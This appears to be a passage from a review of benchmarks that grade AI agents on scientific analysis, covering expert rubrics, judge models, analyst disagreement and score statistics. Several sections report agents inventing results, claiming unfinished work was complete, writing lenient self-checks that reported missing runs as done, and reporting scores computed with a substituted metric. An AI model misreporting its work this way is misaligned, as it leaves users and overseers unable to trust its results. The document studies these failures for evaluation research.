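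Li and Ho design their problems to account for analyses other than the intended one. They run plausible but wrong analyses and check that the results fall clearly outside the tolerance. They also adjust the data so that slightly different cut-offs for removing bad measurements lead to the same result. If a second method still seems defensible, they add evidence against it, make the question more specific or accept its answer too. For example, one outside reviewer noticed that a solver could reasonably weight uncertain ancestry assignments by their probability instead of treating each as definite, so the scorer now accepts both answers.

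These precautions make a failure easier to interpret, but they also remove some of the analyst's work. In one draft problem, two sequencing methods gave contradictory evidence about which mutations lay on the same copy of a chromosome. After a reviewer objected, Li and Ho specified which method the agent should rely on. In a laboratory, deciding which method to trust might have been the hardest part of the job. Every finished problem also has a single best answer, so an agent is never right to conclude that the data can't settle the question.

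Generating the data doesn't guarantee a correct reference answer either. Reviewers found a faulty formula in one simulator and, in another problem, a reference solution that didn't properly implement the intended standard method. Li and Ho corrected both. Outside experts reviewed 82 of the 129 problems, so similar errors could remain in the other 47.

GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28.7% of the problems in June 2026, and a more expensive version, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, passed 31.5%. Li and Ho found that models often detected a warning sign in the data but didn't change their analysis accordingly. Designers can diagnose this failure with some confidence when they planted the warning signs themselves, but they might not know that a real dataset contains one.

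Generated data can also be too clean. *Improving the Realism of Synthetic Clinical Benchmarks Under Utility Constraints* (2026) describes a set of artificial patient records made partly by staff acting out scenarios in a hospital record system. The records have the right format, but this method can make the patients less varied, the pattern of missing entries simpler and the personal details unusually tidy. An agent that handles such records well might still struggle with real hospital records.

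Designers can add difficulties on purpose. In one *AutoSciBench* (2026) task, a program builds a set of DNA fragments that seem to belong to one microbe, and the agent has to find the one that came from another. The program gives the foreign fragment a chemical composition similar to the rest, so an agent that checks only composition will miss it. The agent can still identify it by how often it appears across samples and which other fragments it is linked to. The designers know for certain which fragment is foreign, but real contamination may take forms they didn't consider.

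## Grading open-ended work with expert-written rubrics

A program can check whether an agent has found the foreign DNA fragment in AutoSciBench, because only one choice is right. But much scientific analysis ends in a report that gives a conclusion, the evidence for it and the remaining doubts. Two good reports on the same data may share almost no sentences, so a program can't score them by matching their text to a reference report.

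Exact matching can reject a correct answer or accept one reached through faulty analysis. Suppose the reference answer to a question about a tumour is NECTIN4, a protein that some cancer drugs target. A report that calls it "nectin-4" would fail because of its spelling, unless the scorer's designers had allowed for that variant. The scorer checks only the name, so it would also pass a report that reached NECTIN4 by misreading the data.

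In *COMPOSITE-STEM*, Waters, Nuzzi and Looram (2026) use exact matching to grade 35 of their 70 science and mathematics tasks, judge models for 34, and both for one. They argue that exact matching isn't enough when several answers are valid, but that simply asking a judge model whether an answer is good hides the grading policy, which a rubric makes explicit.

### How a rubric becomes a score

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is an early large example of grading with expert-written rubrics. Agents have to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code, and the rubrics contain 8,316 criteria in total. Each rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's authors. The agents don't see the rubric, so they have to work out from the paper what needs reproducing.

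Each rubric is a tree with a general requirement at the top, such as reproducing the paper's main contributions. The writers divided this into narrower and narrower requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. The judge model marks only these final criteria, each as pass or fail. Every requirement higher up gets the weighted average of the marks below it.

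Suppose a paper has two contributions, and the first has twice the weight of the second. The first has three criteria: the agent wrote the right code (weight 1), the code ran (weight 1), and the results match the paper's (weight 2). If the agent meets only the first two criteria, it scores 2/4, or 50%, on that contribution. If it fully reproduces the second contribution, its total score is (2 × 50% + 1 × 100%)/3, or 67%, even though it hasn't reproduced the more important result.

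Starace and colleagues give credit for code and execution so that scores rise gradually as agents improve. Scores depend heavily on what is graded. In 2025, an agent based on OpenAI's o1 scored 24.4% on the full benchmark and 43.4% on a cheaper version that grades only the code.

The judge grades one criterion at a time, using the paper, the rubric and the ten submitted files it has ranked as most relevant. A human expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt at a paper, while the judge cost about $66.

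### LifeSciBench

*LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a much wider range of work. This OpenAI benchmark has 750 life-science tasks, such as interpreting sequencing data, planning an experiment or criticising someone else's analysis. Its 173 writers all have a doctorate and at least two years' experience in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry. They wrote 19,020 criteria, about 25 per task. A model attempts each task once, with any attached files and internet access, and gives a single final response.

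The rubric writers followed six rules. Each criterion should be specific, test one thing, be answerable with yes or no from the response alone, and rest on the supplied evidence or accepted science. It should also avoid counting the same requirement twice and favour answers that are useful for the decision at hand. Reviewers then checked, among other things, that each question asks for what its rubric rewards. Every task went through at least two rounds of expert review. According to OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench*, each had to have either a verifiable answer or at least 90% agreement among reviewers in the field. This requirement makes the grading more dependable but excludes questions on which experts disagree.

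A response's score is the points it earns divided by the points available, and it passes at 70%. These were the results in June 2026:

| Model | Average score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 57.6% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.9% | 13.0% |

OpenAI made three of the five models tested, including GPT-Rosalind, the life sciences model that performed best. Stronger general models have come out since. GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks but 28.1% of those with attached files or web links. On 109 tasks, it earned at least half the points on average but passed less than 20% of the time. On 171 tasks, no model ever passed.

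Liu and colleagues also asked 453 scientists who hadn't written any of the tasks to assess them. 98.3% agreed that the tasks reflected realistic work, and 96.6% agreed that they were strong items for evaluating a model. These ratings are good evidence of face validity but not of predictive validity, because nobody measured whether a model that passes 36% of the tasks is more useful in a laboratory than one that passes 26%. Liu and colleagues suggest that future work compare benchmark scores with studies of live research settings.

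The scores also depend on whether the automated grader applies the rubrics correctly. Liu and colleagues describe a check in which independent experts scored a sample of responses with the same rubrics. They say they compared the results using measures that included the correlation between scores and the share of matching pass verdicts, but they report no figures, so readers can't tell how often an expert would have overturned a pass or a fail.

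### What the weights and the threshold do

One published LifeSciBench task provides data on gene activity at many small spots across a slice of tissue from a patient with cervical cancer. The model has to sort the spots into four clusters, name the main cell type in each, and recommend the one or two most promising drugs or cell therapies that target a protein more common in the tumour than elsewhere. It must also report how common each target is.

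The printed rubric totals 76 points. The table compares two hypothetical answers. Answer A contains every point on the analysis and the potential targets but recommends nothing. Answer B is perfect except that it doesn't notice the absence of immune cell clusters, and so omits a related warning. Checkpoint inhibitors, a common type of cancer drug, work through the patient's immune cells and may do little where these are scarce.

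| Part of the rubric | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour and connective-tissue clusters | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| No immune cluster | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Potential targets and their figures | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Recommended targets and drugs | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Warning about checkpoint inhibitors | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 76 | 51 (67%, fail) | 63 (83%, pass) |

Answer A fails, as one might want, because it doesn't give the doctor what the question asked for, but it fails by only three points. Answer B passes easily despite missing a fact that could affect treatment. A passing threshold on the total score lets points from anywhere in the rubric make up for any single omission, however serious.

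Answer A's result may differ under the full rubric. The printed version gives the detailed figures for one target, F3, and omits the matching criteria for the other four. If each omitted set is worth six points, as F3's is, the full rubric totals 100 points, and Answer A passes with 75 without recommending any treatment.

Another LifeSciBench rubric, which Liu and colleagues print in full, has a similar problem. The question is whether experiments on mice with transplanted human immune cells are sufficient proof of concept for an Alzheimer's drug. The expected answer is no, which is worth only 5 of the 72 points. The other 67 are for naming particular limitations of the experiments. A response that listed all the limitations but concluded that the evidence was sufficient would score 93%. Such a complete contradiction is unlikely, but a response could easily list most of the limitations and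 end with a qualified yes.

Benchmark designers can avoid this by making essential criteria compulsory. SimuVerity does something similar by multiplying its scores, so that the other scores can't offset a zero on one dimension. If every criterion is compulsory, however, a trivial omission counts as much as a fatal one.

### When an agent does the grading

A judge model that reads only a final response can't check whether the numbers in it came from the data. *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, November 2026) instead uses an agent as the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness, which examines the submitted files and the record of the work. The benchmark has 98 tasks in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, chosen from 647 proposals. The tasks come from published experiments or from experts' own research.

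A judge may need to see the record of an agent's work, as well as its final output, to grade it accurately. In one task, on identifying proteins from human and microbial samples, the agent found that the raw measurement files were unavailable and built a simulated analysis from sequence and annotation tables instead. A judge that saw only the resulting tables might have mistaken them for measurements.

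GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, which also did the judging, scored highest with 57.38 out of 100. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code was next with 57.31, but with so small a gap and few repeated runs, their order doesn't show which is better. Zhang, Han and colleagues hid the entrants' identities from the judge, which prevents open favouritism, but a model that makes a scientific mistake may well mark the same mistake as correct when it grades. They report no comparison between the judge and human experts, and name further validation of the grader as future work.

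They publish one complete rubric, for a task about catalysts made of ruthenium oxide, which help to split water. The agent has to decide which of five explanations best accounts for differences in the catalysts' stability. The 100 points are divided as follows:

| Part | Points |
|---|---|
| Checking that the data are complete | 20 |
| Calculating specified quantities | 30 |
| Comparing the five explanations and choosing one | 25 |
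| Technical report and chain of reasoning | 20 |
| File inventory, formats and figure | 5 |

Choosing the right explanation and stating it consistently is worth only 5 of the 25 points for the comparison. An agent that chose another explanation but did everything else well could score more than 90. This weighting suits a test of careful work, but a reader who sees a 90 would probably assume that the conclusion was right.

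One rule penalizes contradictory answers. If the agent's own data check reports a failure and the agent still chooses an explanation, it gets no points for the data check and at most 2 for the conclusion.

An ordinary program could apply many of the criteria, such as whether the agent counted 232,092 paired points on the curves. Zhang, Han and colleagues rate judge agents as highly suitable for scoring scientific workflows and programs as only moderately suitable, but they didn't test this. A designer could also combine the two, with a program verifying the arithmetic and the judge assessing the argument, as in FrontierChallenge, described below.

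The rubric also gives the agent less freedom than the instructions, which tell it to choose its own analyses. Five points depend on four particular ratios, each correct to within 0.5%. Unless the accompanying file of required fields lists these ratios, an agent that compared the explanations in a different but equally good way would lose the points.

### Research that nobody has done yet

Most rubrics describe a known answer, but *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses them to grade work on open research problems. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. In one, the agent has to adapt a quantum-computing method to hardware on which only neighbouring qubits can interact, and measure how much accuracy is lost. For each problem, the agent receives the original paper with its code and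 data, carries out the research, and writes a new paper.

Since nobody knows the right result, the scientists stated conditions that any successful follow-up would have to meet. They could require a fair baseline, or that every number in the paper appears in a log, without knowing how the experiment would turn out. Claude Opus 5 turned their statements into draft task descriptions and rubrics, and the scientists then made 112 edits. Unlike in PaperBench, the agents are told all the conditions in advance, so they can't fail just because they misjudged what the grader would check.

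The conditions cover three things:

- Integrity: the paper contains no fabricated or untraceable claims.
- Completeness: all the required files and records are there.
- Sufficiency: the work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

A submission is valid only if it meets every condition in all three groups. In autumn 2026, nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 was valid. Of these, 114 failed the integrity check. GPT-6 Astra passed it on 11 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed it. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and in 68 the agent claimed work it hadn't done.

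The zero is partly due to the all-or-nothing rule. GPT-6 Astra met 97.8% of the integrity conditions and 83.6% of the others. If a paper had to meet only 90% of the conditions in a group, GPT-6 Astra would pass integrity on 87% of its papers, completeness on 53% and sufficiency on 27%. Much of the shortfall was also in record-keeping. Of the 135 submissions, 128 lacked adequate files, such as training logs or a plan written before the experiments, while 83 missed a scientific target. Some papers may therefore contain useful results, but a scientist would have to check them line by line before relying on them.

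*FrontierPhysics* (2026) divides the grading of physics research in a related way. Domain experts write a rubric for each task, and a shared set of rubrics covers fabrication, attempts to game the scoring, and general research practice. Sharing rubrics saves work and applies the same standards to every task. Lee and colleagues instead tailor the integrity conditions to each problem, so the judge can look for the specific ways a result in that field could be false.

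### Required deliverables and claims of completion

An agent can do most of a job well and still hand in something its user can't use, so *FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) counts a task as passed only if every required item is present and correct. In one of its 97 released tasks, the agent measures how fast cells close a gap in 18 microscope images. It must submit a script, two tables, two plots and a report, all consistent with each other. Programs check what they can, and GPT-5.6 Sol judges the rest.

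In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex averaged 87.9 out of 100 but passed only 20 of the 97 tasks (20.6%). Grok 4.6 in Claude Code also passed 20. In electrochemistry, the highest average score was 94.9, but no agent passed any of the six tasks.

These pass rates may be somewhat too low because a single wrong verdict from the judge can fail a perfect submission. The judge marks each of its criteria three times, the three results are averaged, and a submission needs 99.9 points to pass. If the judge wrongly rejects a 5-point criterion in one round, a perfect submission scores 98.3 and fails. The risk is greatest for tasks that depend heavily on the judge. In analytical chemistry, 95% of failed submissions lost points on something the judge assessed, compared with 43% in quantum chemistry. The best pass rate was 4% in analytical chemistry and 60% in quantum chemistry. Su and colleagues caution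 that such differences partly reflect how they evaluated each field.

Agents' own reports were no substitute for grading. Su and colleagues searched the final messages of 970 runs in Claude Code for words that claim completion. They found them in 90.1% of the runs that passed and 75.5% of those that didn't, which works out as follows:

| Final message | Passed | Didn't pass | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
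| Claims completion | 109 | 641 | 14.5% |
| Doesn't claim completion | 12 | 208 | 5.5% |

A user who hasn't read the message would put the chance of a pass at 12.5%, and a claim of completion raises that by only two percentage points. Word searches are crude, and some of these messages may also have listed shortcomings. The pass mark is also so strict that one small missing item could make a claim of completion wrong. But 61.2% of the runs that scored below 50 also claimed completion, and those had much more missing.

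Lee and colleagues describe a case in which a check written by Claude Fable 5 failed to catch the agent's own scheduling mistake. The agent planned to test four kinds of mathematical function at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check whether the work was complete, but took the list of expected runs from the schedule rather than the plan, so the program reported 41 of 41 runs complete when four were missing. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 submissions and found overly lenient checks like this in 58.

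An agent may also report a score that it calculated incorrectly. *gwBenchmarks* (2026), a set of tasks on gravitational waves, found that several agents had replaced the required error measure, based on the root mean square, with one based on the average absolute error. For errors of 0, 0, 0 and 4, the root mean square is 2 and the average is 1, so the substitute halves the effect of the one large error. The benchmark recalculates every score independently and ignores those the agents report.

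### How well judges agree with experts

Critics of rubrics worry mainly that a fixed checklist misses errors its writer didn't foresee, that it penalises valid alternatives, and that a judge following it will repeat its mistakes. Comparing the judge's grades with those of human experts can test some of this, depending on what the experts were asked to do. If they use the same rubric, the comparison can show whether the judge applies it correctly, but not whether the rubric is any good, because the experts would repeat its mistakes too.

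PaperBench (Starace et al.) compared its judge's marks with those of experts, who graded partial reproductions of five papers against the rubrics. The judge, o3-mini, had an F1 score of 0.83, where random marking would get 0.49. F1 combines the share of the judge's passes that experts also passed with the share of the experts' passes that the judge also passed. The weaker GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.59 with the same rubrics, so the choice of judge matters even with a rubric.

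The judge's accuracy was also 0.83, so it disagreed with the experts on about one criterion in six. Mistakes in both directions partly cancel out in an average over hundreds of criteria, but not when a submission must meet every criterion to pass. If a submission meets all 50 criteria and the judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each, the submission fails 39% of the time.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) compared how judge models and experts grade scientific reasoning. Agents chose experiments to find out which of 20 mechanisms was behind a simulated chemical reaction. Two judge models scored the agents' written reasoning from 0 to 2 on four skills, and two researchers with chemistry expertise scored 60 passages on two of those skills. For predicting how the rival mechanisms would behave, the judges' ranking of the ten agents correlated at 0.86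 and 0.92 with the two experts' rankings, which correlated at 0.94 with each other. For designing an experiment to tell the mechanisms apart, the judges' ranking correlated at 0.82 with one expert's and 0.58 with the other's, though the 0.58 is too uncertain to rule out zero. These correlations are based on each agent's average over six passages, so agreement on a single passage could be lower.

Lee and colleagues ran a more demanding comparison for Into the Unknown. They asked the scientists open questions about papers by three of the agents, without saying which agent had written each one. They split the replies into separate criticisms, then checked whether the rubric covered each criticism and whether the judge had reached the same verdict.

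| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Covered, and judge agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the goal? | 41 | 41 | 41 (100%) |
| What major weaknesses would a reviewer raise? | 133 | 125 | 104 (78%) |
| Does it approach the quality and impact of your own paper? | 73 | 55 | 35 (48%) |

The scientists had approved the rubrics before they saw any papers, so this is fairly strong evidence against the first worry, at least for errors that reviewers would consider major. Coverage was worse for scientific quality. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how it motivated the new method, but the judge had found many comparisons with earlier methods and rated the motivation as substantive. Lee and colleagues conclude that such judgements should stay with human experts.

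The comparison provides much less evidence about the second worry because it starts from faults that the scientists found. It can't show how often the judge reports faults that they would dismiss, since a judge that rejected everything would agree with every criticism. None of the questions was specifically about integrity, so the count of 114 papers that failed the integrity check relies mainly on the judge's reading of the code and logs.

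The cervical-cancer rubric shows how a checklist can penalise a reasonable alternative. It accepts five proteins as potential targets, but all 22 points for recommendations go to two of them, NECTIN4 and HER3. US regulators have approved tisotumab vedotin, a drug that targets F3, for some cervical cancers, yet a response that recommended it would earn none of those points. The rubric's writer may have had a good reason to exclude F3, since it was also present in 80–90% of the spots outside the tumour. But a judge told to look for NECTIN4 and HER3 can't give credit for a good argument in favour of F3. The DiscoverPhysics judge may have made a similar mistake when it halved the mark for a law that was possibly equivalent to the expected one.

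Using several judges reduces some errors. Waters and colleagues have five models, none of which are among those being tested, vote on each criterion. If each judge were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 94% of the time. Voting doesn't help when the rubric itself is wrong, because all five judges will tend to make the same error.

Having one judge grade the same work several times helps only with random variation. Lee and colleagues had two judges grade the same 52 submissions four times each. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade every time to 86.5% of the submissions, and Claude Opus 5.5 to 57.7%. They chose GPT-6 Astra as the judge, and it is also the top-scoring model on their benchmark. In SciWorkBench and FrontierChallenge, too, the judge is the model with the highest average score. This isn't evidence of bias, since designers may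 simply pick the strongest available model as the judge. Still, regrading some submissions with another company's model would easily remove the doubt. As a related precaution, Kuroki and colleagues discarded every score that a judge had given to its own reasoning.

They also tested whether better marks for reasoning go with better results. They told nine models to work through the four skills that the judges were scoring. All nine models' average marks for prediction rose. Their accuracy in identifying the right mechanism changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically distinguishable from zero.

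## When competent analysts reach different answers

A benchmark with a single reference answer marks every other answer wrong, which is fair only if all competent analysts would reach that answer. In a hypothetical calculation by Li and Ho, six defensible decisions left only 38% of analysts in agreement. Researchers have also measured actual disagreement by giving many people, and more recently many agents, the same data and question.

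### Human analysts

Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, asked 29 teams whether football referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. Their estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and 2 means dark-skinned players have twice the odds of a red card. The teams used 21 different combinations of covariates, the other factors an analysis adjusts for, such as a player's position.

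One possible objection is that this question was unusually open to interpretation. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, therefore drew a stratified random sample of 100 published studies and had at least five analysts re-examine one claim from each. If a benchmark had used the published results as its reference answers, these human analysts would have scored as follows:

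| What the benchmark accepts | Share of human reanalyses that would pass |
|---|---|
| An effect within 0.05 standard deviations of the published one | 34% |
| An effect within 0.20 standard deviations | 57% |
| The same conclusion | 74% |

Most analysts who reached a different conclusion found no clear effect, and only 2% of all reanalyses found the opposite effect. Analysts who rated their statistical expertise higher were no more likely to match the published effects. True disagreement may be greater, because the analysts had access to the original papers and the organisers excluded studies whose results they couldn't reproduce.

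An agent that reached the published conclusion 74% of the time would therefore match the human analysts, even though its score might look mediocre. A score of 95% would be harder to interpret, because the agent might be better at analysis, remember the papers, or be good at guessing which method the original authors had used.

### Agents with the same data

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated the exercise with agents, using the red-card data, a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and a long-running survey of American voters. Each agent got a hypothesis and a precise definition of the quantity to estimate, so two agents couldn't disagree just because one reported an odds ratio and the other a difference in risk. The agents chose how to clean the data, which covariates to include and which statistical model to fit.

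Four language models from 2025 each worked under five sets of instructions. One set was neutral, one described the hypothesis as plausible, one described it as implausible, and two told the agent to look for supporting evidence, one of them by any means. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as auditor, then read the full record of each run and rejected those with serious faults, such as invented results or an estimate of the wrong quantity. It approved 3,303 of the 4,946 runs (67%).

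The approved runs still disagreed, and their estimates on the voter survey fell on both sides of zero. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the most insistent instructions than under the most sceptical ones, by 34 percentage points on the voter survey and 66 on the programming trial. Bertran and colleagues don't state clearly whether these figures include the rejected runs, but they report that the audit narrowed the gap without closing it. The auditor rejected 57% of runs under the most insistent instructions and 23% under the neutral ones. Instructions that only described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a modest effect. The choice of model also affected the results, especially for the red-card data and the programming trial.

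Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, compared GPT-5.2-Codex with the 29 human teams on the red-card question. Three data scientists scored the teams' reports from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes), and the agent scored its own conclusion on the same scale in each of 100 runs. Scores were above 50 for 76% of the human reports and 86% of the agent's runs. The agent's scores clustered around 70 and 40, while the human scores were more evenly spread. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers deliberately varied the agent's inputs, for example by renaming columns or adding a leading statement to the question. Still, a benchmark that counted only "yes" as correct would have failed about a quarter of the human teams.

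### Agents with opposing beliefs

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs about four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and did not tell any to aim for a particular result. Each agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report.

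On all four questions, the reports leaned towards the beliefs the agents had been given. For immigration, 42 human teams with known views had already analysed the same data. The average gap between pro- and anti-immigration agents was 72% as large as the gap between the corresponding human teams.

A second model found no major methodological error in 86% of the 160 reports, and a majority of human reviewers agreed for 78% of a sample of 40. But both the model and the humans saw only a summary of the reported analysis, with about as much detail as a published paper gives, and couldn't see the 99 analyses that the agent had decided not to report.

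These results seem to conflict with those of Bertran and colleagues, who found that stated beliefs had only a modest effect. The findings probably differ because Miao and colleagues' agents had to search through many more analyses. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap grew as they used earlier results to decide what to try next, and again when they chose what to report. For example, one anti-immigration agent treated a negative association as evidence for its view. A pro-immigration agent saw much the same association, suspected that differences between countries were distorting it, and adjusted for them. Either response could be reasonable, but each agent's belief affected which results it questioned.

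### Chance, defensible choices and errors

Two analyses of the same data can differ because of chance, because the analysts made different defensible choices, or because at least one of them made an error.

Researchers can measure chance variation by repeating a run without changing anything. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) had six models write code to analyse government appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, with ten attempts for each combination of settings. Results sometimes differed between attempts with identical settings, even when the models' adjustable randomness was set to zero. Most attempts found no significant relationship, but the estimated slope varied in size and sign. Much of the variation came from small decisions about preparing the data, such as how to order tied records and whether to keep rows with no department name. The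 models couldn't run and revise their code, as agents can, so agents' results may vary by a different amount.

Defensible choices can matter just as much. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) examined 204 of Bertran and colleagues' red-card analyses and found that the method of calculating standard errors was the decision most strongly associated with a verdict of "supported". The same players and referees recur in the data, so analysts have to decide how to allow for records that aren't independent. Suppose two analysts both estimate an odds ratio of 1.31, which is 0.27 on the logarithmic scale. If one calculates a standard error of 0.10, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.08 to 1.59 and the effect is significant, but if the other calculates 0.16, the interval runs from 0.96 to 1.79 and it isn't.

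The agent's errors include invented results, code that doesn't do what its report describes, and conclusions that contradict its own estimate. Rewolinski and colleagues also shuffled each column of their datasets independently, which destroys any relationship between the columns. The agent sometimes still reported a strong relationship, either because it misinterpreted statistical significance or because it tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one.

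A benchmark should deduct points for errors, but not for a defensible choice that differs from the original researchers'. It should also penalise an agent that tries many analyses and reports only the one it prefers, because even if that analysis is sound, the reader can't tell how unusual its result was. Since results vary by chance, a benchmark should run each agent several times and measure reliability separately, so that a lucky run isn't mistaken for skill.

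These causes overlap. Chance can determine which defensible choice an agent makes, or whether it makes an error. Experts also disagree about what counts as an error. In Miao and colleagues' study, agreement among human reviewers averaged only 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Benchmark designers should therefore ask several experts whether a disputed choice is acceptable, preferably before they know which answer it leads to.

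### The arithmetic of repeated runs

For an agent with an independent 80% chance of success on each run, pass@3 (at least one success in three) is 1 − 0.2³, or 99%, and pass^3 (three out of three) is 0.8³, or 51%. But an average of 80% over a whole benchmark can conceal very different patterns:

| Success rates behind an 80% average | At least one of three runs succeeds | All three runs succeed |
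|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 99% | 51% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 60% on the other half | 97% | 61% |
| 100% on four-fifths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 80% | 80% |

In the second row, for example, the chance that all three runs succeed is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.6³, or 61%. An agent with the last pattern always succeeds on the tasks it can do, and running it again on the others doesn't help. Designers need several runs per task to tell these patterns apart.

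Cui and Alexander point out that pass@*k* suits programming, where developers can try several versions of a program and keep one that passes its tests. Data analysis usually has no such test, so pass^*k* is more informative there, but any problem with the reference answer also affects the score. An agent that makes the same defensible choice every time could score zero if that choice leads to a different answer from the reference.

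On most of the 11 datasets that Rewolinski and colleagues studied, five runs were enough to tell whether the agent's conclusion was stable, but the three most ambiguous datasets needed far more. Asking an agent to judge the stability doesn't work well. A supervising agent's estimates of how often a rerun would give a more positive answer had a correlation of only 0.34 with the actual rates.

### Sampling error and paired comparisons

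A benchmark score also depends on which tasks the designers included. If an agent attempts each of *n* tasks once and passes a share *p* of them, the standard error of its score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 30% on 70 tasks, this is √(0.3 × 0.7/70), or 5.5 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 11 points either way, so the agent's success rate on similar tasks could plausibly be between 19% and 41%.

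Running each task three times, as Terminal-Bench-Science does, reduces the margin of error to about 6 points if every task is equally hard for the agent. If the agent always passes some tasks and always fails the others, the extra runs add no information and the margin stays at 11 points. The true margin is usually between the two. None of these figures include the bias from designers choosing tasks because current models fail them.

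Two agents with scores of 30% and 40% on 70 tasks have solved 21 and 28 of them. If they had attempted separate sets of tasks, the margin on the 10-point difference would be about 16 points, so we couldn't say which agent was better. When both attempt the same tasks, we can compare them task by task and ignore the tasks where they got the same result.

Suppose the second agent solved eight tasks that the first failed, and the first solved one that the second failed. The margin on the difference falls to about 8 points. If the agents were equally good, each of these nine tasks would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split of 8 to 1 or more extreme would occur only about 4% of the time. Pairing helps because hard tasks tend to be hard for both agents, which cancels out much of the luck in choosing tasks. If the agents' successes were unrelated, they would differ on about 33 tasks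 and the margin would still be about 16 points.

### Scoring more than one defensible answer

One remedy is for designers to have several experts analyse the data independently and to accept any result within the range of their sound analyses. This works when the analyses differ only slightly. For the red-card question, however, the odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, so designers would have to accept both "no effect" and "nearly three times the odds", and almost any answer would pass.

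Agents can map the range more cheaply than human teams. Miao and colleagues collected 4,392 agent analyses of the immigration question that had passed review, at a cost of about $100. They then defined the *m*-value of a reported result *t* as

*m* = 2 × min[P(*T* ≤ *t*), P(*T* ≥ *t*)]

where *T* is the result of an analysis drawn at random from those that passed. If 2% of these analyses give a result at least as high as the reported one, *m* is 0.04. When they applied this measure to the human teams' results, 13.5% had an *m*-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the same collection.

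A benchmark could use a low *m*-value as a reason to look more closely at an analysis, but not as proof of an error. Bertran and colleagues point out that language models may share blind spots, so an unusual answer might come from the one analyst who noticed a problem. On the immigration question, the central 95% of the agents' results ran from a strongly significant negative effect to a significant positive one, which makes this kind of question unsuitable for a test that scores only the answer.

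Designers can also specify the method, as in BixBench3, if they don't need to test whether an agent can choose one. When Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one team from the red-card study, the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result.

A third remedy is to give credit for stated assumptions. A scorer could keep a reference answer for each assumption and check whether the agent's result is right for the one it states. For instance, an agent that treats repeated records of the same player as related would need to report the wider interval. The scorer would have to read the code as well as the report, because agents don't mention everything they do. Balaji and colleagues found that 7–9% of the decisions in the code they examined were missing from the accompanying text. In one comparison, this rate roughly doubled when a different model did the reading,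 so the true figure is uncertain.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthInsightBench*, instead score how well an agent supports whatever claim it makes. Their benchmark has 40 tasks based on published studies in ten fields. The agent gets the data and a neutral research goal, but not the original conclusion or method. A judge model scores each of the agent's claims on 29 items, with a total of 100 points:

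| What the items cover | Points |
|---|---|
| Whether the claim can be traced to the data and analysis | 45 |
| Whether it survives reasonable changes to the data or method | 15 |
| Whether the agent tested simpler or competing explanations | 15 |
| Whether it holds on independent data | 10 |
| Whether it adds to earlier knowledge | 10 |
| Whether the agent specified what would disprove it | 5 |

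The task score is 0.6 times the best claim's score plus 0.2 times the second-best claim's score, plus up to 10 points for the number of adequately supported claims and up to 10 for matching the original study's findings. The scorer deducts up to 10 points for claims that the agent's own results clearly contradict. For example, two adequately supported claims that score 60 and 50 contribute 46 points for their scores and 6 for their number. The agent's total is then 52 if it disagrees with the original study and 62 if it fully matches both reference findings, whereas a conventional benchmark might have given it 0 or 100.

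In September 2026, Yang and colleagues tested four harnesses with the same low-cost model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Average scores ranged only from 58.4 to 60.3, and paired tests found no reliable difference between any two harnesses. The agents earned 78–81% of the points for traceability but only 11–16% for testing other explanations and 9–14% for robustness. The researchers ran each task once, with the model's reasoning mode off, and a stronger model might do much better.

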